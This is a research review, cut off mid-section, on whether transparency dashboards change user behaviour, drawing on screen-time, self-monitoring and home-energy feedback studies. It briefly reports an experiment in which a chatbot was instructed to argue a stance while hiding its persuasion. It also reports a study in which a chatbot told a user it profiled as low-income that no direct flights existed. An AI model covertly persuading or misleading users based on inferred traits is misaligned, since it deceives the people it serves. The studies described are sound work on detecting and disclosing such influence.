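# Do transparency dashboards about algorithmic influence change what users do?

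## What is a transparency dashboard, and how would we know that it works?

A transparency dashboard shows people a record of their own use of a digital system, or of how that system profiles or influences them. The most familiar example is probably the weekly Screen Time report on an iPhone. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, once the owner switches the feature on, a notification appears each week. Tapping it opens a summary of time spent on the owner's devices, the most used apps, how often the owner picked up the phone, and how many notifications came in. Apple's *Track app and device usage in Screen Time on Mac* describes a bar chart of the same kind of data, with the three most used categories in colour and the rest in grey.

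The report counts minutes per app or website but does not record what the person saw there. Before the feature's release, MacRumors (2018) gave the example of an entry that showed five minutes on its own site but not the pages read. Forty minutes in a video app produces the same bar whether the person watched a cooking lesson or a string of clips they regret. The chart also leaves out why the app showed that viewer those clips. Monge Roffarello argues in *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* that screen time is too coarse a measure for people who use their devices for many purposes, and that most such tools cover only the device they run on. Apple's version can combine time from a person's iPhone, iPad and Mac, but it doesn't count time spent watching someone else's television.

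### Four kinds of display

The Screen Time report is an example of usage feedback, which is information about how much, when or how a person uses something. Step counters and home energy monitors give the same kind of feedback on walking and electricity use, and much of the research on feedback comes from those fields.

A media-diet display summarises what a person has read or watched, for example by topic or political lean. In 2015, Park, Pedro and Oliver tried something similar by giving people feedback on their own mobile browsing habits. None of the participants felt that the feedback offered new insight or made them want to change anything, according to *Personal Informatics, Self-Insight, and Behavior Change*, a review by Kersten-van Dijk, Westerink and colleagues of self-tracking studies up to January 2016.

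Some displays show the user model, which is what a system has inferred about the person using it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built one called TalkTuner in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read an attribute off a neural network's internal activity, on the open chatbot model LLaMa2Chat-13B. A panel beside the chat shows the chatbot's current guess at the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Users can overrule a guess. The guesses affect the chatbot's answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set its user model to low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights existed.

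An influence disclosure is a message telling users that a system is trying to influence them, or how it does so. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed some participants a card before a political conversation with a chatbot. The card quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its attempt to persuade. An in-conversation alert is a disclosure that appears during the chat, next to the reply it concerns. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) developed an interface that does this by tagging replies that use tactics such as flattery or appeals to authority.

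These displays should be judged by different outcomes. Usage feedback and media-diet displays show people their own behavior, which they can check against memory. The natural outcome to measure is what they use, read or watch afterwards. A user model or an influence disclosure shows people something about the machine that they mostly cannot verify. The outcome there may be a corrected profile or a smaller belief shift. Belief shift is the change in a person's rating of a statement from before an exchange to after it.

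### From opening a display to a lasting change

For any of these displays to alter what someone does over months, roughly five things have to happen:

1. The person opens the display, or at least looks at it.
2. They understand it.
3. They form an intention to do something differently.
4. They act on that intention when the occasion comes.
5. The change lasts.

The psychologist William McGuire proposed a similar sequence for persuasive messages in 1968: exposure, attention, comprehension, yielding (coming to believe the message) and retention. People drop out at every step for largely unrelated reasons, so a good result at one step is weak evidence of a good result at the next.

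Users may never open a dashboard. In YouGov's *Screen Time* (2025), a survey of 1,148 US adult citizens, 53% wanted to spend less time looking at screens, but only 17% had ever used an app to track or limit their screen time. The 17% may be an underestimate, because some respondents may not have counted the report built into their phone as an app. Users may also ignore a display that is always in view. Smith and colleagues' first prototype had a panel beside the chat that listed every manipulative tactic detected so far. In a pilot with 12 people, hardly anyone used it. Participants found the amount of information overwhelming and often carried on with the conversation, so the researchers removed the panel.

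People may not understand the information they are shown, as when participants in one self-tracking study could not make sense of their own blood pressure readings. They may also understand it and be unaffected. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of the participants who saw only a label identifying the chatbot as AI correctly recalled it afterwards, yet the chatbot moved their opinions about as much as it moved those of participants who saw no label. This is probably because the label gave them no new information, since 98–99% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew that they had been talking to an AI.

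New information, properly understood, still need not produce an intention. Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues use the term "acceptance epiphanies" for cases in which people learn something about themselves and make their peace with it. One user of a productivity tracker concluded that the unproductive part of the day "just is what it is". (Whether a dashboard has failed such a person is a fair question, and a separate one from whether it changed behaviour.)

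The gap that psychologists have measured best is the one between intention and action. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. They measured effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Intentions rose by *d* = 0.66, a medium-to-large change, and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, a small-to-medium one. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report that 11 experiments on physical activity raised intentions by 0.45 and activity by 0.15. Activity therefore changed a third as much as intentions, whereas behaviour in Webb and Sheeran's experiments changed a little over half as much. Conner and Norman also cite a meta-analysis of experiments that changed attitudes, in which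 attempts to increase a behaviour had larger effects than attempts to reduce one, which is a disadvantage for dashboards meant to reduce phone use.

Surveys show the same gap more crudely. Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson (2026), in *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*, asked 9,750 US adults about their smartphones. Of the 53% who thought they used theirs too much, 62% had tried to cut back in the past year. Among everyone who had tried, a quarter rated themselves very or extremely successful. One explanation, from Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2019) in *Self-Control in Cyberspace*, is that people often reach for their phones out of habit, without conscious thought, and a goal can restrain a habit only if the person has that goal in mind at the time. For example, someone opens Facebook to answer a message, gets absorbed in the news feed and forgets the message. A weekly report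 is unlikely to help with this because it rarely arrives when the person needs the reminder.

The habit of tracking may not last. In one study from the self-tracking review, participants eagerly began logging what they ate but typically stopped after two weeks.

Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, selected from 6,568 search results, of self-tracking tools that came without coaching or other extras. Of these, 21 reported that users gained some insight, but only nine reported behaviour changes of any sort, and only five measured behaviour objectively. Of those five, two found a clear benefit, one found an improvement in one of three experiments, one found an improvement in one of six participants, and one found no improvement.

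The five steps are a simplification, because behaviour can also change without new insight or intentions. People may behave better because something is recording them, which researchers call an observer effect, or because a display interrupts an automatic action. Conner and Norman mention 15 further experiments in Webb and Sheeran's analysis that barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) but still changed behaviour (*d* = 0.20). So researchers who find no change in intentions still have to measure behaviour before they can conclude that a display does nothing.

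### The effect of the offer

Because many people never get past the first step, it matters whose behaviour goes into the average. The effect of the offer is the average change among everyone who receives a tool, including those who never open it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. In its simplest form:

effect of the offer = share who look × average effect among those who look

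Suppose a phone maker offers a weekly report to 1,000 people. The 200 who open it use their phones an average of 10 minutes less a day because of what they see. The other 800 don't change their phone use. Average use across all 1,000 people falls by 0.20 × 10 = 2 minutes a day.

Both numbers are correct. The 10 minutes is the report's effect on people who read it, and the 2 minutes is the effect of the phone maker offering it. A regulator considering whether to require such reports would want the second figure. The smaller effect is also much harder to detect, because the sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect. Other things being equal, detecting a 2-minute difference takes about 25 times as many people as detecting a 10-minute one.

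The formula assumes that the offer does nothing to people who never look. Without that assumption, it needs a second term, which is the share who do not look times the average effect on them. This term could plausibly be above zero. A notification may remind people of their phone use even if they swipe it away, and so may a researcher's questionnaire. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues) combined 116 tests and found that asking people what they intend or expect to do shifts their later behaviour slightly (*d* = 0.24). Suppose that the notification leads the 800 non-readers in the example to cut one minute a day each, which raises the overall average to 2.8 minutes. An analyst using the simple formula would divide by 0.20 and conclude that the readers cut an average of 14 minutes, when they cut 10.

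Comparing people who opened the report with those who didn't would not solve this problem. People who open it are more likely to have already wanted to cut down, and some of them would have done so anyway.

### What a trial needs

Random assignment solves that problem. If the users who get the display are chosen at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including motivation. Any later difference between them is then due to the display or to chance.

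The comparison group should see no feedback. In a 2008 activity-tracking study, people with an activity display on their phones stayed as active over the holidays as they had been before, while people without the display became less active. The display had apparently prevented a decline, an effect that would have been missed without the comparison group. Without a comparison, a tool can also seem to work when it doesn't. People tend to sign up for a phone-use study after an unusually bad spell, and their use would drift back down whatever the researchers did. The comparison group also has to answer the same questionnaires, so that any effect of being asked is the same in both groups. In phone studies, participants in the comparison group can open the built-in report whenever they like, and each one who does makes the measured difference smaller.

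Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment meets several of these demands. They randomly assigned 1,500 UK adults to see no disclosure, the AI label, or the label plus the chatbot's instructions. The server running the chatbot never received the group assignments, so the chatbot could not adapt to them. Drop-out did not differ between the groups. The design cannot show whether a disclosure leads people to avoid the conversation, because everyone had to chat for at least two rounds. The experiment also measured opinions directly after a single chat.

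For habits, logged behaviour is much better evidence than self-report. Someone who has just seen a weekly total will estimate their phone use differently from someone who has not, even if neither has changed how they use their phone. Users' ratings of a tool cannot replace logs either. About half of the respondents in YouGov's survey who had used a tracking or limiting app called it very or somewhat effective, but they could not know what they would have done without it. However, logs can miss behaviour, because people who cut their phone use may spend the time on an unmonitored laptop instead.

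Drop-out can undo the benefits of random assignment. If people who find a display useless or unpleasant leave, the display will look successful among those who remain. The four studies in Kersten-van Dijk and colleagues' review that explicitly discussed drop-out had rates of 7%, 17%, 19% and 44%, with the highest in the study of browsing habits. Researchers should keep logging the behaviour of people who stop using the tool and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

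Another measure is persistence, which is how much of an effect remains after weeks or months, or after the tool is gone. Monge Roffarello writes that experiments on self-control tools, which include timers and blockers as well as reports, are typically short (he gives 21 days as an example) and that researchers rarely keep measuring after they withdraw the tool. He also concludes that the tools do not work in the long term, but experiments that short can't really establish this. It is safer to say that the long-term effect is largely unmeasured.

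Even a careful trial can overestimate a display's effect on the public because its participants are volunteers. They are more likely than other people to look at the display, and those who look are more likely to want to change, so both factors in the formula come out too high. Several studies in the self-tracking review recruited people who already tracked themselves, some through the forum of a self-tracking community. Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner on 19 people, all of whom already used chatbots and 16 of whom were students or researchers. This sample was reasonable for collecting reactions to a prototype, but it provides little evidence of how the wider public would use such a panel after the first session.

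Novelty pushes in the same direction. People explore a new display because it is new, and the studies that handed out self-tracking tools had participants use them for only five weeks on average. People also respond less to a message as they see it repeatedly, which is called habituation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of their disclosure may weaken in this way. In the invented phone report example, if 60% of people open the report in the first week and 10% in the third month, and those who open it always cut 10 minutes a day, the average effect across everyone offered the report falls from 6 minutes a day to 1. A trial that ended after a week would have measured only the 6-minute effect.

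## When does seeing a record of one's own behaviour change it?

The usual psychological answer comes from control theory, which Charles Carver and Michael Scheier applied to human behaviour in a 1982 paper. It treats a person pursuing a goal somewhat like a thermostat. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, use the example of a dieter who wants to lose two pounds a week. The process then runs in a loop:

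1. The goal sets a standard, here two pounds a week.
2. The dieter checks the current state, for example by stepping on the scales.
3. The dieter compares the two and notices any gap.
4. If there is a gap, the dieter tries harder or does something differently, and later checks again.

A transparency dashboard supplies the information for step 2 and sometimes helps with step 3, for instance by drawing a target line across a chart. The user has to do the rest, so the loop can fail at several points.

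Someone without a goal has nothing to compare the record with. Four hours a day on a phone is a problem for a person who wanted to spend two, but means little to someone who has never thought about it. People who do have a goal may avoid looking at the record. Others look and see that they have missed their goal, but don't know what to change. For example, a household can't tell from a monthly electricity total whether the freezer or the tumble dryer is using too much.

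The information may also come too late to affect the choice it concerns, as with a weekly phone report or a letter about last month's electricity. Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues add in *Overcoming Salience Bias* (2018) that the pleasure of a hot shower is immediate, whereas few people have any idea how much energy it uses.

Monitoring can even make behaviour worse. In one experiment that Harkin and colleagues cite, people who monitored their sun exposure with a UV meter spent more time in the sun, used less protection and burned more than people without a meter. The readings may have reassured them that they could safely stay out longer, but this is a guess. A screen-time report could similarly lead someone who expected a higher number to spend more time on screens.

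### What monitoring and feedback do on average

Harkin and colleagues pooled 138 experiments with about 20,000 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a programme that prompted them to monitor their progress towards a goal, and measured how often participants then did so. The programmes had a very large effect on how often people monitored their progress (*d* = 1.98) and a small to medium effect on the progress itself (*d* = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.48). The first figure is probably inflated, because many experiments did not record how often the comparison group monitored its progress, and in those cases the reviewers had to assume that it never did.

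The 0.40 estimate may also be too high. Small experiments with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and a standard correction for this cut the estimate to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues argue that the correction lowers the estimate too much when results vary as widely as these did. The 70 larger experiments averaged 0.33, so the true average is plausibly between 0.2 and 0.35.

Most dashboards are private, and private monitoring was associated with much weaker effects. Programmes in which people monitored alone and told nobody had an average effect of 0.19, compared with 0.47 where they reported their results to someone and 0.55 where they monitored in public. Effects were also larger when participants wrote their results down (0.43 against 0.29). A weekly phone report that only the owner sees, and never has to write down, falls into the weaker group in both comparisons. Whether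 people had to seek the information out or simply received it made no detectable difference to goal progress. All of these comparisons are between different experiments, so other features of the programmes could explain the results. For example, programmes in which people report their results may also have more encouraging nurses.

People mostly changed the thing they monitored. Monitoring a behaviour, such as snacking, had an effect of 0.79 on behaviour but no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight (0.14). Monitoring an outcome had an effect of 0.62 on outcomes but did not reliably change behaviour (0.17, from only four experiments). By the same logic, showing people how many minutes they spend on their phones is more likely to change their phone use than their sleep or mood.

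This may help explain why activity trackers have a mixed reputation. In Harkin and colleagues' review, self-monitoring had an average effect of 0.59 in experiments on physical activity and 0.30 in experiments on weight. In a weight-loss trial that John Jakicic and colleagues published in 2016, the group with wearable trackers lost less weight than the comparison group. A tracker counts steps, and weight also depends on food, so it would not have been surprising if the trackers had made no difference. It is harder to explain why they seem to have done harm. People who saw a good step count may have felt entitled to a bigger dinner, but this is speculation, like the explanation for the UV meters.

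All but one of the 138 experiments concerned health. In the exception, participants were asked to track how they spent their time. Applying these averages to phones or news feeds therefore means extrapolating from health studies, and from people who had mostly joined a programme to improve something they cared about.

An older review, Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), covers a broader range of situations in which people were told how well they were doing a task. It combined 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by *d* = 0.41 on average, almost the same as in Harkin and colleagues' review, but more than a third of the effects were negative. If the effects follow a bell curve, an average of 0.41 with a third of the values below zero implies a standard deviation of about 0.95, more than twice the average. Some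 of that spread is sampling error, but Kluger and DeNisi found that it could not explain the negative effects.

In a later summary of the work, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that feedback about failure and feedback about success differ in their average effects. They suggest that the effect depends on where the feedback directs attention. Feedback tends to help when it keeps attention on the task, and to help less or do harm when it turns attention to the self. On this view, the message "you opened this app 40 times today" could prompt one person to move the icon and another to brood about having no willpower.

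A more recent review, *Behavior Change Support Systems from a Self-Control Theory Perspective* (Enkmann, 2026), examined 49 studies of 72 digital features meant to help people stick to their own goals. Tools that relied on goal setting, feedback or imagining obstacles, without a concrete plan, worked in three of eight tests. Tools that added a plan, often of the form "if this happens, I will do that", worked in 14 of 21. Self-tracking in the situation where people make the choice, such as live feedback on the contents of a grocery basket or on how economically someone is driving, worked in six of eight.

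Control theory would predict this pattern, since a plan gives people a way to act and live feedback removes the delay. But the evidence is weak. Enkmann counted a tool as effective if it had a consistent, statistically significant effect on at least one relevant outcome, regardless of the size of the effect or the quality of the study. With only eight tests in each group, a difference as large as three versus six would arise by chance about three times in ten.

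### People who would rather not know

All of this assumes that people look at the record. Webb, Chang and Benn (2013), in *‘The Ostrich Problem’*, collected evidence that people often choose not to, even when the goal matters to them. In a 2012 survey of Britons who worried about their finances every day, only 10% checked them at least monthly. Many people with diabetes rarely test their blood sugar, although the test is quick and cheap. Investors are less likely to check how their shares are doing when they expect them to have done badly.

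Webb and colleagues use the term only when people deliberately avoid or reject available information. It covers someone who reads a bank statement and refuses to think about what it means, but not someone who gives up on a confusing nutrition label.

One explanation for why people avoid records of their own behaviour is that their motives conflict. They want accurate information about themselves and want to improve, which gives them reasons to look. But they also want to think well of themselves and keep a consistent picture of who they are, which can give them reasons not to. One patient with diabetes described the blood glucose meter as "telling me I'm being bad" and didn't use it that day. In a laboratory experiment, participants who believed they had done badly on a set of anagrams were less likely to choose further anagrams that would reveal their ability.

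Chang, Webb and Benn (2017), in *Why Do People Act Like the Proverbial Ostrich?*, later asked people why they didn't monitor their goals. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included that their progress was poor and that the information would require a change in their beliefs or an action they did not want to take. These answers fit the anagram result, although people may not know their own motives very well.

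Selective viewing is a serious problem for a display that people can ignore. Suppose someone opens the weekly report after a week of light use but swipes the notification away after a week of heavy use. Over a few months, this person will see mostly good news and miss the reports that would show a gap between their intended and actual use. The same problem arises across users if those with the most to change are the least likely to look.

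People sometimes have good reason to avoid a record of their own behaviour. Webb and colleagues cite research in which beginners preferred to hear about what they had done well, because it kept them motivated. An accurate report early on could make such beginners give up. Avoidance can also change. In Harkin and colleagues' experiments, people monitored themselves much more often once a programme prompted them to. Designers can also put the information where people will see it without looking for it.

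### Letters about electricity

Some of the best evidence on whether seeing a record changes behaviour for long comes from home energy reports. Opower, a company that works for electricity utilities, posts these to households every month or every few months. The first page compares the household's recent electricity use with that of 100 similar homes nearby. The second gives more detail on the household's own use and some energy-saving tips.

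Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied the three longest-running programmes, which covered 234,000 American households. Households were randomly assigned to receive letters or not. After about two years, the recipients were randomly assigned to keep receiving them or stop. The second assignment let Allcott and Rogers measure how well the effect lasted after the letters stopped, and separately the benefit of sending more.

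Households were sent the letters without having to sign up. About 2% opted out, but the analysis included them, along with households that threw the letters away unopened. The results therefore measure the effect of offering the letters rather than of reading them.

In the second year, households that received letters used 0.64 to 0.85 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day less than the comparison group, depending on the site. They would otherwise have used about 30 kWh a day, so the saving was 2–3%. One kWh runs a 60-watt light bulb for about 17 hours.

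Allcott and Rogers could track the effect of each letter at one site because its meters recorded electricity use every day. Use fell by 0.3 to 0.4 kWh a day within about ten days of the first letter, then gradually rose. Among households that received quarterly letters, about half of the initial saving had gone within two months. The next letter started the cycle again, a pattern Allcott and Rogers call "action and backsliding".

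The total saving at this site grew from 0.44 kWh a day in the first year to 0.64 in the second, even though the immediate response to each new letter shrank after the first four to less than a fifth of its earlier size. The smaller responses look like habituation, but households had settled at a lower level of use. A researcher who measured only the immediate responses would wrongly conclude that the letters had nearly stopped working.

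Savings also lasted longer once households had received letters for two years. At one site, the daily saving shrank between the early quarterly letters at a rate that would cut it by 0.708 kWh over a year. After the letters stopped for good, the yearly rate was 0.113 kWh at that site and 0.178 and 0.090 kWh at the other two.

The difference is easiest to see in an example. Allcott and Rogers' model puts the average saving at this site at 0.631 kWh a day when the letters stopped, adjusted to mild weather. With the slower rate of decay:

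saving after *t* years = 0.631 − 0.113 × *t*

A household that saves 0.631 kWh a day when the letters stop still saves 0.518 kWh a day after one year and 0.405, or 64% of the original amount, after two. If the saving keeps shrinking by 0.113 kWh a day each year, it reaches zero after about 5.6 years. At the faster rate from the early letters, 0.708 kWh a day each year, it would reach zero in a little under 11 months. Over the first two years without letters, the household saves a total of about 378 kWh at the slower rate and about 103 kWh at the faster one.

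The date when the saving reaches zero is very uncertain, because the data end two and a half years after the letters stopped and the estimate assumes a straight-line decline. The decay rate also has a wide margin of error (0.02 to 0.21), which would put that date anywhere from 3 to 30 years away. The comparison between the two rates is much more reliable.

Allcott and Rogers think that repeated letters led people to form lasting habits, such as turning off lights, or to install durable equipment, such as efficient bulbs. Large purchases explain little of the lasting effect. At one site, 48 in every 1,000 households that were sent letters joined the utility's schemes for efficient appliances, insulation and heating or cooling systems, compared with 44 in every 1,000 in the comparison group. Allcott and Rogers can't separate the effects of habits from those of small purchases with their data.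 The distinction matters for dashboards because an efficient bulb keeps saving electricity after its owner loses interest, and few changes to a phone work like that. Deleting an app might be the nearest equivalent, but a user can reinstall it in a minute.

Households that kept receiving letters after two years saved 50–60% more over the rest of the study than households whose letters had stopped.

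### A meter in the shower

Home energy reports cover the whole house and arrive long after the energy is used. Tiefenbeck and colleagues tested feedback on a single activity while it was happening. They gave 697 Swiss households a small shower meter that can display how much water and energy the current shower has used so far.

In a two-month study, live feedback during showers cut energy use by about 22% from an average of 2.6 kWh per shower. The full effect appeared the first time people saw the feedback and did not fade during the study. Participants also became better at estimating how much water they used. They saved mainly by taking shorter showers rather than by turning down the flow. According to a press release from the German science news service idw, information about past showers had virtually no additional effect.

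The same households had previously taken part in a smart meter trial, in which feedback on their total electricity use saved 0.2 kWh per household per day. The shower meter saved 1.2 kWh, although it covered only one activity. The comparison was not randomised, since the trials took place at different times and one measured electricity while the other measured hot water. But both trials drew on the same pool of households, so the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of people who took part.

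The shower meter saved 1.2 kWh a day, less than twice what Opower's letters saved in their second year. The percentages make the difference look about tenfold because the meter's 22% cut is in the energy used for showers, while the letters' 2–3% cut is in all household electricity. Opower also sent its letters to people who had not asked for them, whereas the Swiss households had volunteered.

Trials with volunteers have overstated how much electricity people save when they have an in-home display. Across 33 trials, savings averaged 2.6% in the most rigorous ones, which used representative samples, and 8.2% in small ones with volunteers and a lot of contact with the researchers.

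Researchers later installed the shower meter in 265 rooms at six Swiss hotels to see whether it would work on people who had not volunteered for a study. The guests also did not pay for their hot water. In a randomly chosen 60% of the rooms, the display showed the water and energy used so far, an efficiency grade from A to G, and a polar bear on an ice floe that melted as the shower went on. In the other rooms it showed only the water temperature. Across 19,596 showers, guests with the full display used 11.4% less energy, a saving of 0.215 kWh per shower from an average of 1.88.

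The percentage saving is only half as large as in the household study, but volunteering may not be the reason. Most guests stayed a night or a few, so the fairest comparison is with each household's first three showers with feedback. In those, households saved 0.46 kWh per shower, about 0.245 kWh more than hotel guests. However, hotel showers used 0.74 kWh less to begin with, probably because more of the hotels had water-saving shower heads. In the household study, each extra kWh of initial use went with an extra saving of 0.32 kWh. At that rate, hotel guests would save 0.74 × 0.32 ≈ 0.24 kWh less per shower, which is almost exactly the difference. The close match is probably partly luck, because the calculation applies a relationship from one setting to another. Still, the hotel result is compatible with volunteers and non-volunteers responding about equally.

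Neither experiment measured what happens after the meter is removed. The household result held for two months with the display still in place, which is a weaker kind of persistence than Allcott and Rogers found.

Fang, Goette and colleagues (2020) compared reports with live feedback in a three-month experiment on showering. Reports improved knowledge but did not reduce energy use. Live feedback reduced energy use considerably, and adding reports made that effect over 50% larger. The 2021 version of the paper, *Complementarities in Behavioral Interventions*, concludes that reports mainly improve knowledge of environmental impacts, while live feedback mainly makes people notice what they are using.

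This seems to conflict with the press release's claim that information about past showers added almost nothing. A possible explanation is that a total for an earlier shower is much like what the bather has already seen, whereas a report can explain what the total means. The failure of the reports on their own doesn't contradict the Opower results, because detecting a saving of 2 or 3% takes a very large sample, and a smaller trial could easily miss it.

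### Timing, comparison, repetition and goals

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Type of feedback | When people see it | Comparison with other people | Repetition | Was the goal already there? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-monitoring, 138 experiments | Varies | Too rare to assess | Varies | Usually | *d* = 0.40, or 0.19 after correction |
| Home energy reports | Weeks later | Yes, with 100 similar homes | Monthly or quarterly for two years or more | Not necessarily, since households did not sign up | 2–3% less electricity in the second year |
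| Shower meter at home | During the shower | No | Every shower for two months | Probably, since households volunteered | 22% less energy per shower |
| Shower meter in hotels | During the shower | No | Every shower for a night or a few | Not necessarily, and guests had no bill to pay | 11.4% less energy per shower |

Timing looks important, but the shower meter also showed how much a single action was using, and the person could end that action at any moment. In-home displays of a household's total electricity use are up to date too, yet Tiefenbeck and colleagues report that recent smart-meter trials found savings of only 2–5%. Someone looking at such a display has to work out which appliance is responsible before acting. So feedback probably has to be both prompt and about what the person is doing at that moment. A running total of the day's screen time is prompt, but it may not be specific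 enough.

Comparison with other people is not essential, because the shower meter worked without it, but it may account for much of the effect of Opower's home energy reports. Every report combined it with personal feedback and tips, so the trials can't show how much each contributed. Harkin and colleagues found too few experiments on comparison with others to analyse it.

Repetition mattered much more for the letters than for the meter, which had its full effect at once. The early letters prompted short bursts of effort, and people needed many letters before their savings could last without reminders. In Harkin and colleagues' review, longer programmes did no better than shorter ones, but that analysis concerned the length of monitoring and gives little evidence about which effects remained after it ended.

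Control theory fits the evidence on goals least well. In its strict form, the theory implies that people who don't care about saving energy should ignore the display. Yet hotel guests, who had no financial reason to save and had not volunteered, used less on average. In the household study, the fifth of participants who cared least about the environment still saved 0.5 kWh per shower, two-thirds of the 0.75 kWh saved by the fifth who cared most.

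The display may have given guests a goal. Its grades from A to G and melting ice floe show what counts as a good shower, and guests who had never thought about this could have adopted that standard immediately. Guests may also have felt that the hotel was watching them. The other rooms had a temperature display partly to control for this, but a meter that shows energy use could still make people feel more observed than one that shows only the temperature.

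Tiefenbeck and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that many showers include some use that comes from inattention and that the person doesn't particularly value. People can easily give this up once they notice it, even if they care only slightly about energy. The savings support this, since the fifth of participants who had used the most energy saved 1.47 kWh per shower, almost three times the average. If Tiefenbeck and colleagues are right, a record of phone use should reduce use most among people whose use is largely absent-minded, and little among people who spend just as long on their phones but enjoy it.

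## Do screen-time reports reduce phone use?

Apple and Google both launched screen-time tracking in 2018. Soon afterwards, Laura Zimmermann, a researcher at IE University in Spain, ran a field study with 242 participants as part of a workshop on attention. Students switched the feature on and sent in screenshots of their usage graphs. *Your Screen-Time App Is Keeping Track* (Zimmermann, 2021) reports on this study and a separate online experiment with 139 participants.

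The students seemed motivated to cut back, since around 90% of respondents to a survey at the university said they wanted to use their phones less and had already tried to. Zimmermann writes in *Why We Prefer Awareness Over Action in the Attention Economy* that participants became significantly better at estimating their screen time. Many also enjoyed the tracking and said it gave them a sense of control. But the screenshots showed no fall in overall use, and 48% of participants said that tracking had not changed their behaviour. The researchers had not asked participants to try the feature's time limits and other restrictions, and few used them.

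Most of these students had therefore looked at the record, understood it and wanted to change, but did not act. The other 52% presumably thought tracking had changed something, or weren't sure. Since average use did not fall, either some of them were mistaken or other students' use went up.

Zimmermann describes no comparison group that went without tracking, so the result could hide a benefit. If phone use normally rises during a term, a flat line would mean that tracking had held it down. And if the phones started recording only when the study began, students who cut their use on the first day and stayed at that level would also have flat graphs, because there would be no earlier data to compare.

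*Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* covers a longer period, with 187 undergraduates uploading screenshots of their iPhone reports every week for 12 weeks in autumn 2020. Their hours of use and number of pickups did not change from week to week. The study concerned stress rather than feedback, and it took place during the pandemic, when students had fewer alternatives to their phones. It is still some evidence that looking at the reports every week does not gradually reduce phone use.

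### People prefer the tool they expect to do less

In Zimmermann's online experiment, people preferred tools that only informed them over tools that blocked apps or nudged them, even though they rated the informational tools as less effective for reducing screen time. The pattern was strongest among those most dependent on their phones.

Zimmermann's explanation draws on symbolic self-completion, a psychological theory that people can get a feeling of progress from a gesture that stands for their goal. Switching on a tracker would then feel like doing something about one's phone use, and may even take the place of doing something. A simpler explanation for the preference is that a report is easier to ignore than a block. If trackers work as a substitute for action, offering one could make people less likely to set a limit, whereas the offer does no harm if people just dislike restrictions.

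A group in Frankfurt found a similar split between what people use and what they think works. *Can software tools help to avoid distraction during digital learning?*, a summary from the education research institute DIPF, describes a survey of 273 students, 175 of whom said digital distractions caused them serious problems. About 49% of those 175 used no self-control software. Respondents rated a plain display of usage time as the least helpful feature of such software. Biedermann's doctoral thesis, *Technological Responses to Distracting Media Multitasking in Academic Learning* (2023), which includes the survey, reports that opinions of self-observation tools were lowest where media use was strongly habitual. This fits the earlier point about people reaching for their phones out of habit.

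### What a review of self-control tools found

The same group had already reviewed the experimental evidence in *Digital self-control interventions for distracting media multitasking* (Biedermann, Schneider and Drachsler, 2021). They searched five research databases and identified 28 interventions. Some blocked apps or websites, some asked users to set goals, and some displayed statistics on device use. Interventions that relied purely on making people more aware of their use were "barely effective".

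Biedermann and colleagues had low overall confidence in the results because the studies were small and short, and often left unclear the setting in which people used the tools. Biedermann's thesis adds that most of the studies recorded only one device. This probably makes the tools seem more effective than they are, since a student who closes a website on a laptop can open it on a phone. The small effects of the awareness tools may therefore be even smaller.

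Not every usage display has failed, though. In *Don't Waste My Time*, Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues (2016) tested a computer program called meTime. A small panel, always on screen, showed the five applications the person had used most in the past 30 minutes, with a coloured band for each. The longer someone spent on Facebook, the taller the Facebook band grew.

In the first of two deployments, 17 office workers and 44 students used their computers for two days with the panel and two days without it. About half started with the panel. Participants knew the program logged their activity on all four days, so the comparison mostly separates the effect of seeing the record from the effect of being recorded. On days with the panel, people spent less time on social media, email and browsing, and less time online overall, but they did not spend more time in work applications. The second deployment,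 with students, produced largely the same results. It also lowered students' opinion of their own ability to focus.

The panel had several advantages over a weekly phone report. People didn't have to open it, it concerned what they were doing at that moment, and they mostly saw it on working days, when they meant to be doing something else. Of the 12 people Whittaker and colleagues interviewed before settling on the design, 11 wanted to see recent activity rather than weekly or monthly totals. But two days is too short to show whether people would stop noticing the panel, and the logs covered only computers. Participants could also delete entries from their logs before handing them over, and they may well have deleted embarrassing ones, such as an hour on Facebook. This would bias the comparison only if people deleted more from one kind of day than from the other.

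### Control groups that also track

Whittaker and colleagues' comparison is unusual. In many trials of ways to reduce phone use, the control group also monitors its own screen time, so those trials cannot measure the effect of monitoring.

Zimmermann and Sobolev (2023), in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, for example, compared a black-and-white screen and self-imposed time limits with a control condition in which people monitored their own use. An earlier conference paper on the trial, *Digital Nudges for Screen Time Reduction* (2021), gives the sample as 112 students over three weeks and calls this condition "tracking-only". If the effects simply add up, average use in such a trial looks like this:

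tracking-only group = usual use + effect of tracking

limits group = usual use + effect of tracking + extra effect of limits

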